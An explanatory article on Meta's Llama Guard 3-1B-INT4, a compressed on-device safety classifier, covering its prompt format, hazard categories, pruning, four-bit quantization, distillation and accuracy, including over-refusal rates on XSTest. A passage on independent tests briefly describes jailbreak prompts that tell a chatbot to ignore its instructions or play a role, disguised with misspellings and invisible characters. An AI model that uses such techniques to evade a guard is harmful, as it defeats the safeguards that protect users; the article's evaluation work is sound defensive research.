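# Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4: a compressed safety classifier that runs on phones

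## What the model does and why it had to be small

Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 is a small language model that labels messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Meta released it alongside the Llama 3.2 language models on September 25, 2024, at its Connect conference. In a paper that November, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) described how they built it. The INT4 model, for short, takes up about 440 MB and runs on an Android phone's ordinary processor. The "1B" in its name is its number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up a neural network), rounded to the nearest billion. "INT4" refers to the four-bit integers that store most of the parameters.

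A guard model is a separate model that checks whether a chatbot's input or output breaks a safety policy. Its verdict goes to the app, not the user, and the app can then block the message, replace it with a refusal or let it through. Developers also train chatbots themselves to refuse harmful requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on that generation of models, treats the guard as a supplement that gives developers more control by letting them turn it on only for certain harms and balance missed violations against needless refusals separately for each category. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) still calls the dedicated guard model the prevailing design.

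Meta released the first Llama Guard, with 7 billion parameters, in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built it from Llama 2 because they found existing moderation services, such as OpenAI's, unsuited to chatbots. None of those services separated the risk in a user's request from the risk in the chatbot's answer, and each enforced a single fixed policy. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, followed in 2024 (*ExpGuard*, 2026), and Llama Guard 3-8B, built on Llama 3.1 8B, came out in July 2024. The two 1B models arrived two months later. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 3-1B from Llama 3.2 1B, then pruned and quantized it to get the INT4 model, reducing the size from 2,858 MB to 438 MB (Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2*, 2024).

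### One classification, step by step

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies the text that a developer has to send to the model. Ollama's *llama guard3*, a download page for people who run models on their own computers, has a conversation that can illustrate this format. In it, a user asks how to adopt a llama, and the chatbot tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one.

To check that reply, the developer assembles a prompt in four parts. The first is an instruction to look for unsafe content in "Agent" messages, Agent being Meta's word for the chatbot. The second is the policy, a numbered list of hazard categories with a marker line before and after it. The third is the conversation, marked off in the same way, with each turn labeled User or Agent. The fourth asks for an assessment of "ONLY THE LAST" Agent message and specifies the format of the answer. The first line must read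 "safe" or "unsafe", and if the message is unsafe, a second line must list the violated categories, separated by commas.

The guard model then continues the text, as any language model does. For the llama exchange, it writes "unsafe" and, on the next line, "S2", the code for non-violent crimes. If a message broke two rules, that second line might be "S1,S2". For a harmless message, the model writes only "safe". Earlier turns stay in the prompt only as context. In Meta's sample conversation about the colors of an apple and the sky, the model classifies only the final answer, that the sky is blue.

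To check a user's prompt, the developer changes the role in this text from Agent to User and removes the chatbot's reply, which must not be included. A response check needs both messages because the meaning of an answer often depends on the question. For example, "about two grams" could be an amount in a cake recipe or an overdose.

A user's prompt and the chatbot's response can receive different verdicts. Asking how to adopt a llama is safe, but a response advising the user to steal one is not. Inan and colleagues made the same point with a tiger. The prompt can also be unsafe and the response safe, as when someone asks for instructions for a bomb and the chatbot declines. An app that checks both therefore has to run the guard model twice per exchange, which is a greater burden on a phone than on a server.

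### The hazard categories

The list's 13 categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks. They are violent crimes (S1), non-violent crimes (S2), sex-related crimes (S3), child sexual exploitation (S4), defamation (S5), specialized advice (S6), privacy (S7), intellectual property (S8), indiscriminate weapons (S9), hate (S10), suicide and self-harm (S11), sexual content (S12) and elections (S13).

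Some of these names don't describe their categories well. In Meta's model card for the two 1B models, S2 covers fraud, drug crimes and hacking as well as theft. S6 covers specialized financial, medical or legal advice, but also any assurance that a dangerous activity is safe. S13 covers only false statements about electoral systems and processes, such as when or where to vote. Judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require up-to-date facts that a small model may lack, so Meta recommends a more complex system for apps that are highly sensitive to these hazards.

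Because the list is part of the prompt, a developer can drop a category, reword it or write a new one. Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard to handle such changes. In some training examples, they randomly deleted categories that the message did not violate. In others, they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the list it was given. They also shuffled the numbering to stop the model from memorizing which code went with which harm.

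Llama Guard 3-8B has a fourteenth category, S14, for code interpreter abuse. It covers attempts to misuse chatbots that can run programs, for example to launch a denial-of-service attack or break out of the container that isolates the code. Meta did not optimize Llama Guard 3-1B for S14 and recommends the 8B model to developers who need it. The 1B models handle only text, and Meta supports them in eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai.

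### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose a test set holds 100 unsafe messages and 300 safe ones, and a guard model flags 90 of the unsafe messages and 30 of the safe ones. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, here 90 of 120, or 0.75. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the model caught, 90 of 100, or 0.90. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would:

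F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe messages that the model wrongly flagged, 30 of 300, or 0.10.

Unlike FPR, F1 depends on the mix of safe and unsafe messages in the test. If the test had 3,000 safe messages instead of 300, the same model would flag about 300 of them. Recall and FPR would stay the same, but precision would fall to 90 of 390, or 0.23, and F1 would fall to 0.37.

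For English responses, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* reports a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931, an F1 score of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 0.040. These figures imply that roughly 43% of the test messages were unsafe, a higher share than in most people's chats. If the same false positive rate held for someone who uses a phone assistant to draft emails, the guard would flag about four in every hundred harmless messages, and nearly all of its flags would be false alarms because so few of the messages would be unsafe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* acknowledges that adding safeguards leads to more refusals of harmless prompts.

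The probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word can serve as a score, and developers can choose how high it must be before a message counts as unsafe. A higher cutoff brings fewer false alarms but more misses.

### Inside the network

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding layer works as a lookup table that turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers in the 1B models. The vectors then pass through a stack of decoder blocks, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. The MLP expands the vector into a wider layer of hidden neurons and then shrinks it back to its original length. After the last block, the output layer converts the final vector into a score for each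 of the about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. The first token of a guard model's answer should be "safe" or "unsafe".

The embedding and output layers need a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so they stay large when the rest of the network shrinks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *MobileLLM* that these layers hold more than 20% of the parameters in a 125-million-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,000, compared with 3.7% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

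### Why memory is the limit

According to Meta's release announcement, running a chatbot on the phone can make answers feel instantaneous and keeps private messages off the cloud. A guard model on a distant server would undo much of this because every message would have to be sent there for inspection, so the guard has to run on the phone too. Fedorov and colleagues designed Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 for "resource-constrained devices", where memory is the first resource to run out.

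A phone usually has enough flash storage for the model file, but the parameters also have to fit in working memory, or DRAM, while the model runs, and the operating system and other apps share that memory. Liu and colleagues, five of whom also worked on the INT4 model, advised that one app should use no more than 10% of a phone's DRAM. The phones they considered had 6 to 12 GB, so the limit for an app was 600 MB to 1.2 GB.

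The older guard models are far too large for that allowance. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB, more than all the memory in any of those phones. Meta's 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3-8B is about 40% smaller but would still need nearly 10 GB. Llama Guard 3-1B is much closer at 2,858 MB, which at two bytes per parameter means it has more than 1.4 billion parameters, not the 1 billion its name suggests. Only the INT4 model, at 438 MB, is under 600 MB, and even it has to share the app's allowance with the chatbot it checks.

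Larger models also drain the battery faster. Liu and colleagues estimate that a model uses 0.1 joules per token for every billion parameters. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model producing 10 tokens a second would drain a fully charged iPhone in under two hours.

The 10% rule is more a guideline than a hard limit, and the best phones now have more memory. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Meta, reports an increase from 4 GB on the iPhone 13 to 12 GB on the iPhone 17, and puts the limit for a single app at roughly 5 GB. The uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B would fit within that limit, but it would leave less than half of the memory for the chatbot.

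Cheap phones have gained much less memory. According to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), a market research note, the average phone of 2026 has 8.5 GB, but most entry-level models have around 4 GB. High memory prices are pushing mid-range phones back to 8 GB, and manufacturers are working with app developers to cut memory use. A tenth of a 4 GB phone's memory is 400 MB, slightly less than even the INT4 model takes up.

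## How the model was cut to 440 MB

Fedorov and colleagues first removed a quarter of the decoder blocks and narrowed the MLPs in the rest, which reduced the model's published size from 2.8 GB to 2.1 GB. Storing most of the remaining weights in four bits reduced it to 0.9 GB, and doing the same to the embedding layer reduced it to 0.5 GB. Finally, they discarded nearly all of the output layer, which brought the model to 0.4 GB.

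Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 and Llama Guard 3-1B both start from the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B. The INT4 model was compressed before and during its own fine-tuning, rather than derived from the finished Llama Guard 3-1B. Any difference in accuracy between the two therefore reflects different training as well as compression.

### Where the megabytes went

The dimensions in Meta's code are enough to rebuild these sizes. Each vector has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the embedding layer and the output layer each hold 262.7 million weights. In a pruned decoder block, the attention part has four matrices with 10.5 million weights in total, and the MLP has three matrices of 2,048 × 6,400, or 39.3 million. That makes 49.8 million per block, and for the whole pruned model:

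12 × 49.8 million + 2 × 262.7 million ≈ 1,123 million

This matches the published count. The table continues the calculation for the other steps, assuming two bytes for each scaling factor, an extra number that four-bit storage requires (explained below).

| After this step | Parameters (millions) | Calculated size (million bytes) | Calculated size (binary GB) | Published size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
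| Start, 16 bits per weight | 1,498 | 2,997 | 2.79 | 2.8 |
| Removing blocks and neurons | 1,123 | 2,246 | 2.09 | 2.1 |
| Four-bit blocks and output layer | 1,123 | 962 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Four-bit embedding layer | 1,123 | 585 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Trimming the output layer | 860 | 451 | 0.42 | 0.4 |

The published figures are in binary units, in which a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes. In a public copy of the model that Fedorov and colleagues released, the compiled file is 458 million bytes, or 437 binary megabytes, which explains the "440MB" in their paper. The calculated size is about 7 million bytes smaller than that file, which also contains the program code and some small unquantized parts.

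Four-bit storage accounts for most of the reduction. Pruning blocks and neurons removed 375 million weights, which would take up 750 MB at 16 bits each but only about 190 MB at four bits. Without pruning, the file would be around 640 MB, just over the 600 MB that an app could use on a 6 GB phone under the 10% rule.

The paper describes the result as seven times smaller than Llama Guard 3-1B. That ratio comes from the rounded sizes, 2.8 GB and 0.4 GB. With the unrounded 2,858 MB and the compiled file's 437 MB, it is 6.5. The 2,858 MB figure also counts one table of weights twice. Llama 3.2 1B uses the same table for its embedding and output layers, so it really has about 1.24 billion parameters. Fedorov and colleagues counted a second copy because XNNPACK, the library of processor routines that Meta used on the phone, cannot share a table with the embedding layer. The documentation for ExecuTorch,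 PyTorch's software for running models on phones, lists the ordinary 16-bit Llama 3.2 1B as a file of 2,358 binary megabytes, which is the size with one copy. The INT4 model is about 5.4 times smaller than that file.

### Choosing what to remove

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2024) describes the method Meta followed. Developers run sample text through a trained model, score each part by how much it seems to contribute, delete the lowest-scoring parts and retrain what is left.

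For decoder blocks, Meta's score compares the vector that enters a block with the vector that leaves it:

similarity = average of (x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ × ‖x_out‖)

The cosine similarity between a block's input and output vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a block receives (1, 0) and puts out (1, 0.1), the similarity is 0.995. That block is a good candidate for removal because the next block would receive nearly the same input without it. A block that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) has a similarity of 0, and removing it would change the next block's input much more.

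Fedorov and colleagues write that blocks with low similarity between input and output make only a small update and can therefore be removed, which is the reverse of the actual rule. The metric comes from *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which defines a block's influence as 1 minus the similarity and removes the blocks with the highest similarity, and so the lowest influence. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same rule. The error is probably only in the wording, because a model that had lost its most influential blocks, which Men and colleagues found tend to be the first few and the last, would be hard to repair. Meta has not said which four of the 16 blocks it removed.

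Deleting blocks seems to harm classification less than it harms writing. When Men and colleagues removed about 27% of Llama 2 7B without retraining it, its score on a summarization test fell from 19.4 to 0.7, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that is much closer to a guard model's job, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0.

Similarity is still only a rough guide to which blocks matter. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed blocks one at a time from three models and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. The similarity ranking misplaced a block at least slightly in 93.8% of cases and substantially in 53.6%. In the model OLMo, block 16 barely changed its input, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. Small changes can matter because later blocks can amplify them enough to determine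 the answer.

Hinostroza and colleagues recommend deleting each block in turn and measuring accuracy on the actual task. This takes a lot of computation for a large general-purpose model, but a guard model with 16 blocks and one task would need only 16 test runs. Meta's fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage from a poor choice of blocks, and Meta published no comparison with other choices.

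To narrow the MLPs from 8,192 to 6,400 hidden neurons, Meta scored each neuron by its average squared output:

importance of neuron k = average of (h_k)²

Here h_k is the number that neuron k passes to the MLP's last matrix. Deleting a neuron takes out its 2,048 weights from each of the three matrices, so deleting 1,792 neurons removes 11 million weights per block.

Squaring favors neurons that fire rarely but strongly. A neuron that puts out 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest scores 1, while one that always puts out 0.5 scores 0.25. With average absolute values, the order would flip, to 0.1 and 0.5. Muralidharan and colleagues got their best results by averaging absolute values over each text and then combining the texts by root sum of squares. Using squares at both stages, which ranks neurons much as Meta's formula does, did poorly, and the gap remained after retraining. Meta's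 model card instead mentions an "average l2 norm", which could mean something closer to the better method. The model card also gives the amount of sample data as about a thousand batches, while the paper gives a few thousand, at 256 examples per batch.

Meta departed from the NVIDIA recipe by cutting both depth and width. Muralidharan and colleagues advise cutting only width for models of up to 15 billion parameters. In their test, after brief retraining, a model with only its width cut reached a loss (prediction error) of 2.049. A slightly larger model with both cut reached 2.062, and models with only their depth cut reached at least 2.155. NVIDIA's follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), does not combine depth and width cuts either. This is weak evidence that Meta chose badly, because the first two losses are close and the tested models were general-purpose and several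 times larger than Meta's classifier. The basic recipe is still in use. The Polish-language *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes the same block score and ranks neurons by average absolute output.

### Storing weights in four bits

Four bits can represent only 16 values, here the integers from −8 to 7. Meta divides the weights that feed each output of a layer into groups of 256, and each group gets its own scaling factor s, the step between neighboring values. The rounded version of a weight θ is

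Q(θ) = s × clip(round(θ / s), −8, 7), with s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 7.5

The clip function replaces anything below −8 with −8 and anything above 7 with 7.

If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, the step is 0.15 / 7.5 = 0.02. A weight of 0.031 is 1.55 steps, which rounds to 2, so it becomes 0.04. The largest weight is 7.5 steps, which rounds to 8 and clips to 7, so it becomes 0.14. If the same group also contains an outlier of 0.75, the step grows to 0.1, and many of the ordinary weights can round to 0. The weight of 0.031, for example, is now only 0.31 of a step, so it becomes 0.

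Smaller groups limit that damage but need more scaling factors. In an example from ExecuTorch's documentation, Llama 3 8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.9 to 9.4 with groups of 128 and to 9.7 with groups of 256. Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024), which covers the chat versions of Llama 3.2, describes groups of only 32. Using groups of 32 in the guard model's decoder blocks would have added about 33 MB.

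Activations, the numbers passed between layers, get eight bits each, which allows 256 levels. Just before each matrix multiplication, the software finds the smallest and largest values in a token's vector and spaces the levels evenly between them. If a vector runs from −1.0 to 4.1, the step is 5.1 / 255 = 0.02. Each token has its own scale, so an extreme value in one token does not widen the steps for the others. Calculations outside these layers stay at 16 bits.

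### Training with the rounding in place

Rounding a finished model is the simplest way to quantize it, but ExecuTorch's documentation warns that the 1B and 3B Llama models are prone to losing accuracy that way. Meta therefore used quantization-aware training (QAT), which simulates the rounding during fine-tuning. The training software keeps a precise copy of every weight, rounds it for each pass through the network, and measures the rounded network's error.

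Training calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error. Rounding interferes with this because a slight change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated effect is zero and the weight would never move. The usual fix, the straight-through estimator, applies rounding when the model computes its output but ignores it when calculating corrections. The corrections accumulate in the precise copy of each weight. With a rounding step of 0.02, a weight of 0.031 rounds to 0.04 until training pushes it below 0.03, when it starts rounding to 0.02.

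Liu, Oğuz and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-QAT*, measured how much QAT helps. With four-bit weights and eight-bit activations, LLaMA-7B's average on eight common-sense reasoning tests fell from 66.2 to 61.9 after plain rounding, but only to 64.4 with QAT. The 13-billion-parameter model's average fell from 68.0 to 66.4 after plain rounding and to 67.2 with QAT. The smaller model lost more from rounding, and QAT recovered half or a little more of the loss in each model. They also tried clipping outliers to keep the steps small, but this damaged the models so badly that fine-tuning could hardly repair them. Meta also avoids clipping, since it sets its steps by the largest weight in each group.

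The embedding layer did not go through this training. Once the decoder blocks and output layer were at four bits, the embedding layer was still at 16 and took up more than half of the file, although it held only 23% of the parameters. Fedorov and colleagues rounded it to four bits in groups of 32 and report that accuracy was "largely unaffected", but give no figures. The model card also gives a group size of 256 for this layer. The released file fits the paper better. It is 458 million bytes, and the calculated size is 451 million with groups of 32 in this layer and 437 million with groups of 256.

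### Keeping 20 tokens out of 128,000

A guard model needs very few of the output layer's rows, and Meta kept those for 20 tokens:

- the words "safe" and "unsafe";
- the numbers 1 to 14;
- the letter "S", the comma, the line break and the marker that ends the answer.

The model calculates each token's score from that token's row alone, so deleting the other rows leaves these 20 scores unchanged. The deletion cuts the layer from 262.7 million weights to 40,960 (2,048 × 20), which saves 131.3 million bytes at four bits per weight. The software then expands the 20 scores back into a list for the full vocabulary, so developers can use the model as before.

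Pruning the output layer works because Meta knew in advance every answer the classifier should give. The model can no longer explain a verdict or write an ordinary sentence. It also can't output the number 15 as a single token, so a developer who adds a custom hazard category should reuse one of the 14 existing codes. The embedding layer has to stay complete because users can type anything.

A chatbot may need any word in its vocabulary, so its developers can remove less from the model. *Compact* (2025) drops only rare tokens from general-purpose models, on the grounds that they contribute little to most tasks. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.2 1B keeps the full output layer at eight bits, and its file is still more than 1 GB.

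The trimming mostly removes extra storage that was needed because XNNPACK, the phone software, cannot share one table between the embedding and output layers. If it could, trimming would save almost no storage. It would still reduce computation, since the full output layer would account for about 30% of the weights the pruned model multiplies for each token it writes.

### Training data and the larger teacher

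For English, Meta started with the original Llama Guard's data. It used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to generate responses to prompts from hh-rlhf, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and labeled the results by hazard. It added human-written and synthetic conversations in other languages, some with several turns. According to the model card, Meta also collected harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, to reduce false alarms. Neither document gives the number of examples. Training counted errors only on the verdict, so the model did not have to learn to predict the conversation.

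In ordinary fine-tuning, the correct answer is a single label. In distillation, the small model, or student, tries to match the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to every possible next token. Meta minimized the cross-entropy between the two:

loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and training averages the result over the answer tokens. Suppose the teacher gives a borderline message a probability of 0.7 for "unsafe" and 0.3 for "safe". A student that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. One that gives "unsafe" 0.99 has a loss of 1.39, so training makes it less confident. With a plain "unsafe" label, the overconfident student would have the lower loss, 0.01 against 0.36. Distillation therefore teaches the student how close a case is and which hazard categories are plausible, which is useful to developers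 who set their own cutoff for blocking messages.

The paper's introduction names Llama Guard 2-8B as the teacher, but its method section and the model card name Llama Guard 3-8B, so that model is more likely.

Fedorov and colleagues report that distillation raised the F1 score by 1.3 percentage points on Meta's internal test data, compared with standard fine-tuning. They do not say which languages the result covers or how much the score varies between training runs. Meta calls the improvement "substantial" in the model card. Muralidharan and colleagues compared the two kinds of retraining on a pruned 4-billion-parameter model, using the same amount of computing power for each, and got mixed results. Distillation raised the model's MMLU score from 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve, to 37.8%, but raised its score on a common-sense test by only 0.2 points.

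Distillation is the only step for which Meta published results with and without it. It is unknown how much accuracy the model lost to the removed blocks, the narrower MLPs or four-bit storage, or whether a different mix of cuts would have given a better classifier at the same size.

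## How accurate it is compared with the larger models

According to Meta's figures, the INT4 model classifies English about as well as the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B and somewhat worse than Llama Guard 3-8B. In most other languages, it wrongly flags more harmless messages than either. Meta has published two conflicting versions of these figures, and nobody outside Meta appears to have published an accuracy test of the INT4 model.

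### Meta's test

Meta tested the models on an internal collection of messages labeled by the MLCommons hazard taxonomy, which it also used in training them. It has not published the messages or stated their number in the model card. The English result for Llama Guard 3-8B is identical to the one Meta reported for that model's judgments of chatbot responses, so the English test probably consisted of responses. The card's only separate results for users' prompts come from XSTest, a small public test.

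Meta used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a baseline. It gave GPT-4 the taxonomy in a prompt but no task-specific training or worked examples, a setup known as zero-shot prompting.

The results below come from a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each cell shows the F1 score, then the false positive rate.

| Language | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 3-1B | INT4 model | GPT-4 |
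|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 / 0.040 | 0.899 / 0.090 | 0.904 / 0.084 | 0.805 / 0.152 |
| French | 0.943 / 0.036 | 0.939 / 0.012 | 0.873 / 0.072 | 0.795 / 0.157 |
| German | 0.877 / 0.032 | 0.845 / 0.036 | 0.835 / 0.145 | 0.691 / 0.123 |
| Italian | 0.873 / 0.038 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.753 / 0.20 |
| Spanish | 0.875 / 0.023 | 0.837 / 0.083 | 0.852 / 0.104 | 0.711 / 0.169 |
| Portuguese | 0.860 / 0.060 | 0.763 / 0.114 | 0.830 / 0.109 | 0.738 / 0.207 |
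| Hindi | 0.871 / 0.050 | 0.680 / 0.057 | 0.564 / 0.114 | 0.709 / 0.206 |
| Vietnamese | 0.890 / 0.034 | 0.723 / 0.130 | 0.792 / 0.171 | 0.741 / 0.148 |
| Indonesian | 0.915 / 0.048 | 0.875 / 0.083 | 0.833 / 0.121 | 0.787 / 0.169 |
| Thai | 0.834 / 0.030 | 0.749 / 0.078 | 0.831 / 0.114 | 0.688 / 0.168 |

The two small models perform too similarly in English to rank. Their false positive rates differ by 0.006, which would be three messages in a test with 500 safe ones.

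The INT4 model and Llama Guard 3-1B both average an F1 score of 0.82 across all ten languages, compared with 0.89 for Llama Guard 3-8B. But the INT4 model has the highest average false positive rate, at 11%, compared with 8% for the 1B model and 4% for the 8B model.

F1 can hold steady while false alarms increase, because a model that flags more messages also tends to catch more of the unsafe ones. In German, the INT4 model's F1 score is only 0.010 below the 1B model's, but its false positive rate is four times as high. If the German test had the same share of unsafe messages as the English one, about 43%, recall rose from roughly 0.77 to 0.85. A developer could reverse some of the increase in flagging by raising the cutoff for "unsafe", but Meta published only one pair of figures per model and language, so it is unclear whether the two models' F1 scores would still be close at the same false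 positive rate. In French, the false positive rate rose from 1.2% to 7.2%, and recall fell from about 0.90 to 0.85 on the same assumption about the share of unsafe messages.

The INT4 model has a higher F1 score than GPT-4 in every language except Hindi. This is weak evidence that it is the better classifier, because the Llama Guard models learned Meta's interpretation of the taxonomy from labeled examples and, according to the model card, a guard model tends to do best on tests that follow its own policy. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how the INT4 model would compare with current general-purpose models.

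### Where the paper and the model card disagree

Fedorov and colleagues conclude that the INT4 model's moderation scores are "comparable or superior" to those of Llama Guard 3-1B. In their table, the INT4 model's F1 score is higher in three of eight non-English languages, the same in one and lower in four. Its false positive rate is the same in two and higher in six. The table therefore does not support their claim that the INT4 model has a better F1 score and a better false positive rate in five of the eight languages. They may have reached five by counting as wins the tie and German, where the INT4 model's F1 score is only 0.004 lower.

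The paper's figures also differ from the model card's. In Hindi, the INT4 model's F1 score is 0.782 in the paper and 0.564 in the card. The German gap is 0.004 in the paper and 0.010 in the card. In Portuguese, the card shows a slightly lower false positive rate for the INT4 model, while the paper shows no improvement. Comparisons between models should therefore use figures from only one of the two documents.

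Hindi matters most here because it is one of the eight languages Meta supports. If the Hindi messages had the same mix of safe and unsafe as the English ones, the model card's figures imply that the INT4 model would catch only about 45% of the unsafe Hindi messages.

Someone uploaded the card with a public copy of the model in about October 2024, the month before the paper came out. Meta may have retrained the model, corrected some labels or rerun the test in between, but neither document mentions the discrepancy. The card came with the released files, which is a reason to think its figures describe the model people can download. A developer with Hindi-speaking users would be wise to plan for the lower score or run a new test.

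The paper leaves out two of the model card's tests, Thai and XSTest. The INT4 model did well in Thai, a supported language, with an F1 score of 0.831 against 0.749 for the 1B model, but it did badly on XSTest. The paper does include Vietnamese and Indonesian, which Meta does not support.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest measures exaggerated caution. It has 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 harmful prompts. These totals make it possible to convert the rates in the model card into counts.

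| Model | Harmful prompts caught (of 200) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 250) | F1 / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 167 | 11 | 0.884 / 0.044 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 151 | 17 | 0.821 / 0.068 |
| INT4 model | 139 | 38 | 0.737 / 0.152 |
| GPT-4 | 188 | 32 | 0.895 / 0.128 |

The INT4 model flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts as the 1B model, a difference of 21 that is unlikely to be chance. It also caught fewer harmful prompts, though that difference, 12 out of 200, could be chance. Changing the cutoff would not close the gap, because it would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

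Meta had added harmless prompts of this kind to the training data, but the INT4 model seems to have lost some of the benefit, either because it was compressed or because it was trained differently.

### False alarms in ordinary use

Suppose an app checks 1,000 English messages, of which 20 are unsafe. At the rates in Meta's English test, the INT4 model would wrongly flag about 82 of the 980 safe messages, and Llama Guard 3-8B about 39.

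The share of flags that are correct also depends on recall. Meta published a recall of 0.931 for the 8B model. For the INT4 model, the F1 score and false positive rate imply a recall of about 0.915 if 43% of the test messages were unsafe. Each model would then catch 18 or 19 of the 20 unsafe messages, but only about 18% of the INT4 model's flags would be correct, compared with 32% of the 8B model's. If half of the test messages were unsafe, the same calculation gives recalls of 0.89 and 0.92 but the same two percentages.

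In English, the INT4 model would miss hardly any more unsafe messages than the 8B model, but it would produce twice as many false alarms. An app that blocked everything the INT4 model flagged would block one in 12 harmless messages. In German, the card's figures imply about 142 false alarms per 980 safe messages, compared with 35 for the 1B model and 31 for the 8B model.

More of the flags would be right in an app with a larger share of unsafe messages. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a version of ToxicChat, a public collection of real requests to a chatbot, in which 362 of 5,083 prompts (7%) were harmful. In an app with that share, about 45% of the INT4 model's flags and 64% of the 8B model's would be right.

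### Independent tests of the uncompressed model

Outside researchers have tested Llama Guard 3-1B, and their results range from complete failure to beating the 8B model. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in how they ran the tests.

The worst result comes from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which compared classifiers that run on ordinary processors with guard models that run on graphics chips. The researchers gathered 43,523 prompts, 55% of them malicious, from nine collections of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training) and related material. They used three test sets. The first had 5,924 prompts from all nine collections. The second had 3,296 prompts from five collections that the researchers had not used to train their own classifiers. The third contained the first set's prompts, disguised with misspellings,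 invisible characters and digits in place of letters.

Llama Guard 3-1B scored an F1 of 0.000 on all three test sets, so it caught essentially nothing. Majhi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the test and Meta's hazard categories. Many jailbreaks tell the chatbot to ignore its instructions or play a role without naming any harm on Meta's list, so "safe" is the correct answer under Meta's policy.

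That explanation does not fit the second set. Its sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain plain requests for help with harmful acts, the kind of prompt Llama Guard is supposed to flag. WildGuard, another guard model, scored 0.899 on the same set. A score of zero on 3,196 malicious prompts looks more like a fault in the setup, although Majhi and colleagues rule out an error in reading the model's answers. One possible cause is the input format. Meta's sample code on Hugging Face writes each message as a list of labeled parts, and a program that supplied plain text instead might give the guard model a blank message to judge. The study also cites the INT4 paper under the wrong title and first author, which suggests some carelessness.

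In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared existing guard models with their own on six safety benchmarks in four languages. In English, Llama Guard 3-1B had an average F1 score of 0.452, far below the 8B model's 0.634. On XSTest, their score for the 8B model (0.884) matches Meta's model card, but they got 0.434 for the 1B model, while the card reports 0.821.

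The 1B model's scores are close to chance, which suggests that something went wrong when Deng and colleagues ran it. Flagging prompts by coin flip would score about 0.47 on XSTest. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where 31% of the messages are harmful, a coin flip would score 0.38, while the 1B model scored 0.368 and the 8B model 0.790. The 1B model's average score was also almost the same in English, French, German and Spanish, as one would expect if its answers had little to do with the messages.

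Deng and colleagues' results for the 8B model seem sound. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested that model on two of the same benchmarks and got similar F1 scores. They got 0.822 on OpenAI's benchmark, compared with Deng and colleagues' 0.790, and 0.682 on BeaverTails, compared with 0.701.

The most informative comparison is in *SafeRoute*, by Lee and colleagues, which tested the 1B and 8B models on 1,689 prompts and responses from the public dataset WildGuardMix, 282 of them harmful. The 1B model had an F1 score of 0.670 and the 8B model 0.705. The gap of 0.035 is close to the 0.040 in Meta's English test, but both scores are much lower. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of harmful messages, since Meta's English recall and false positive rates would give F1 scores of about 0.77 and 0.87 on this mix. The rest probably comes from harder examples and a different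 definition of harm.

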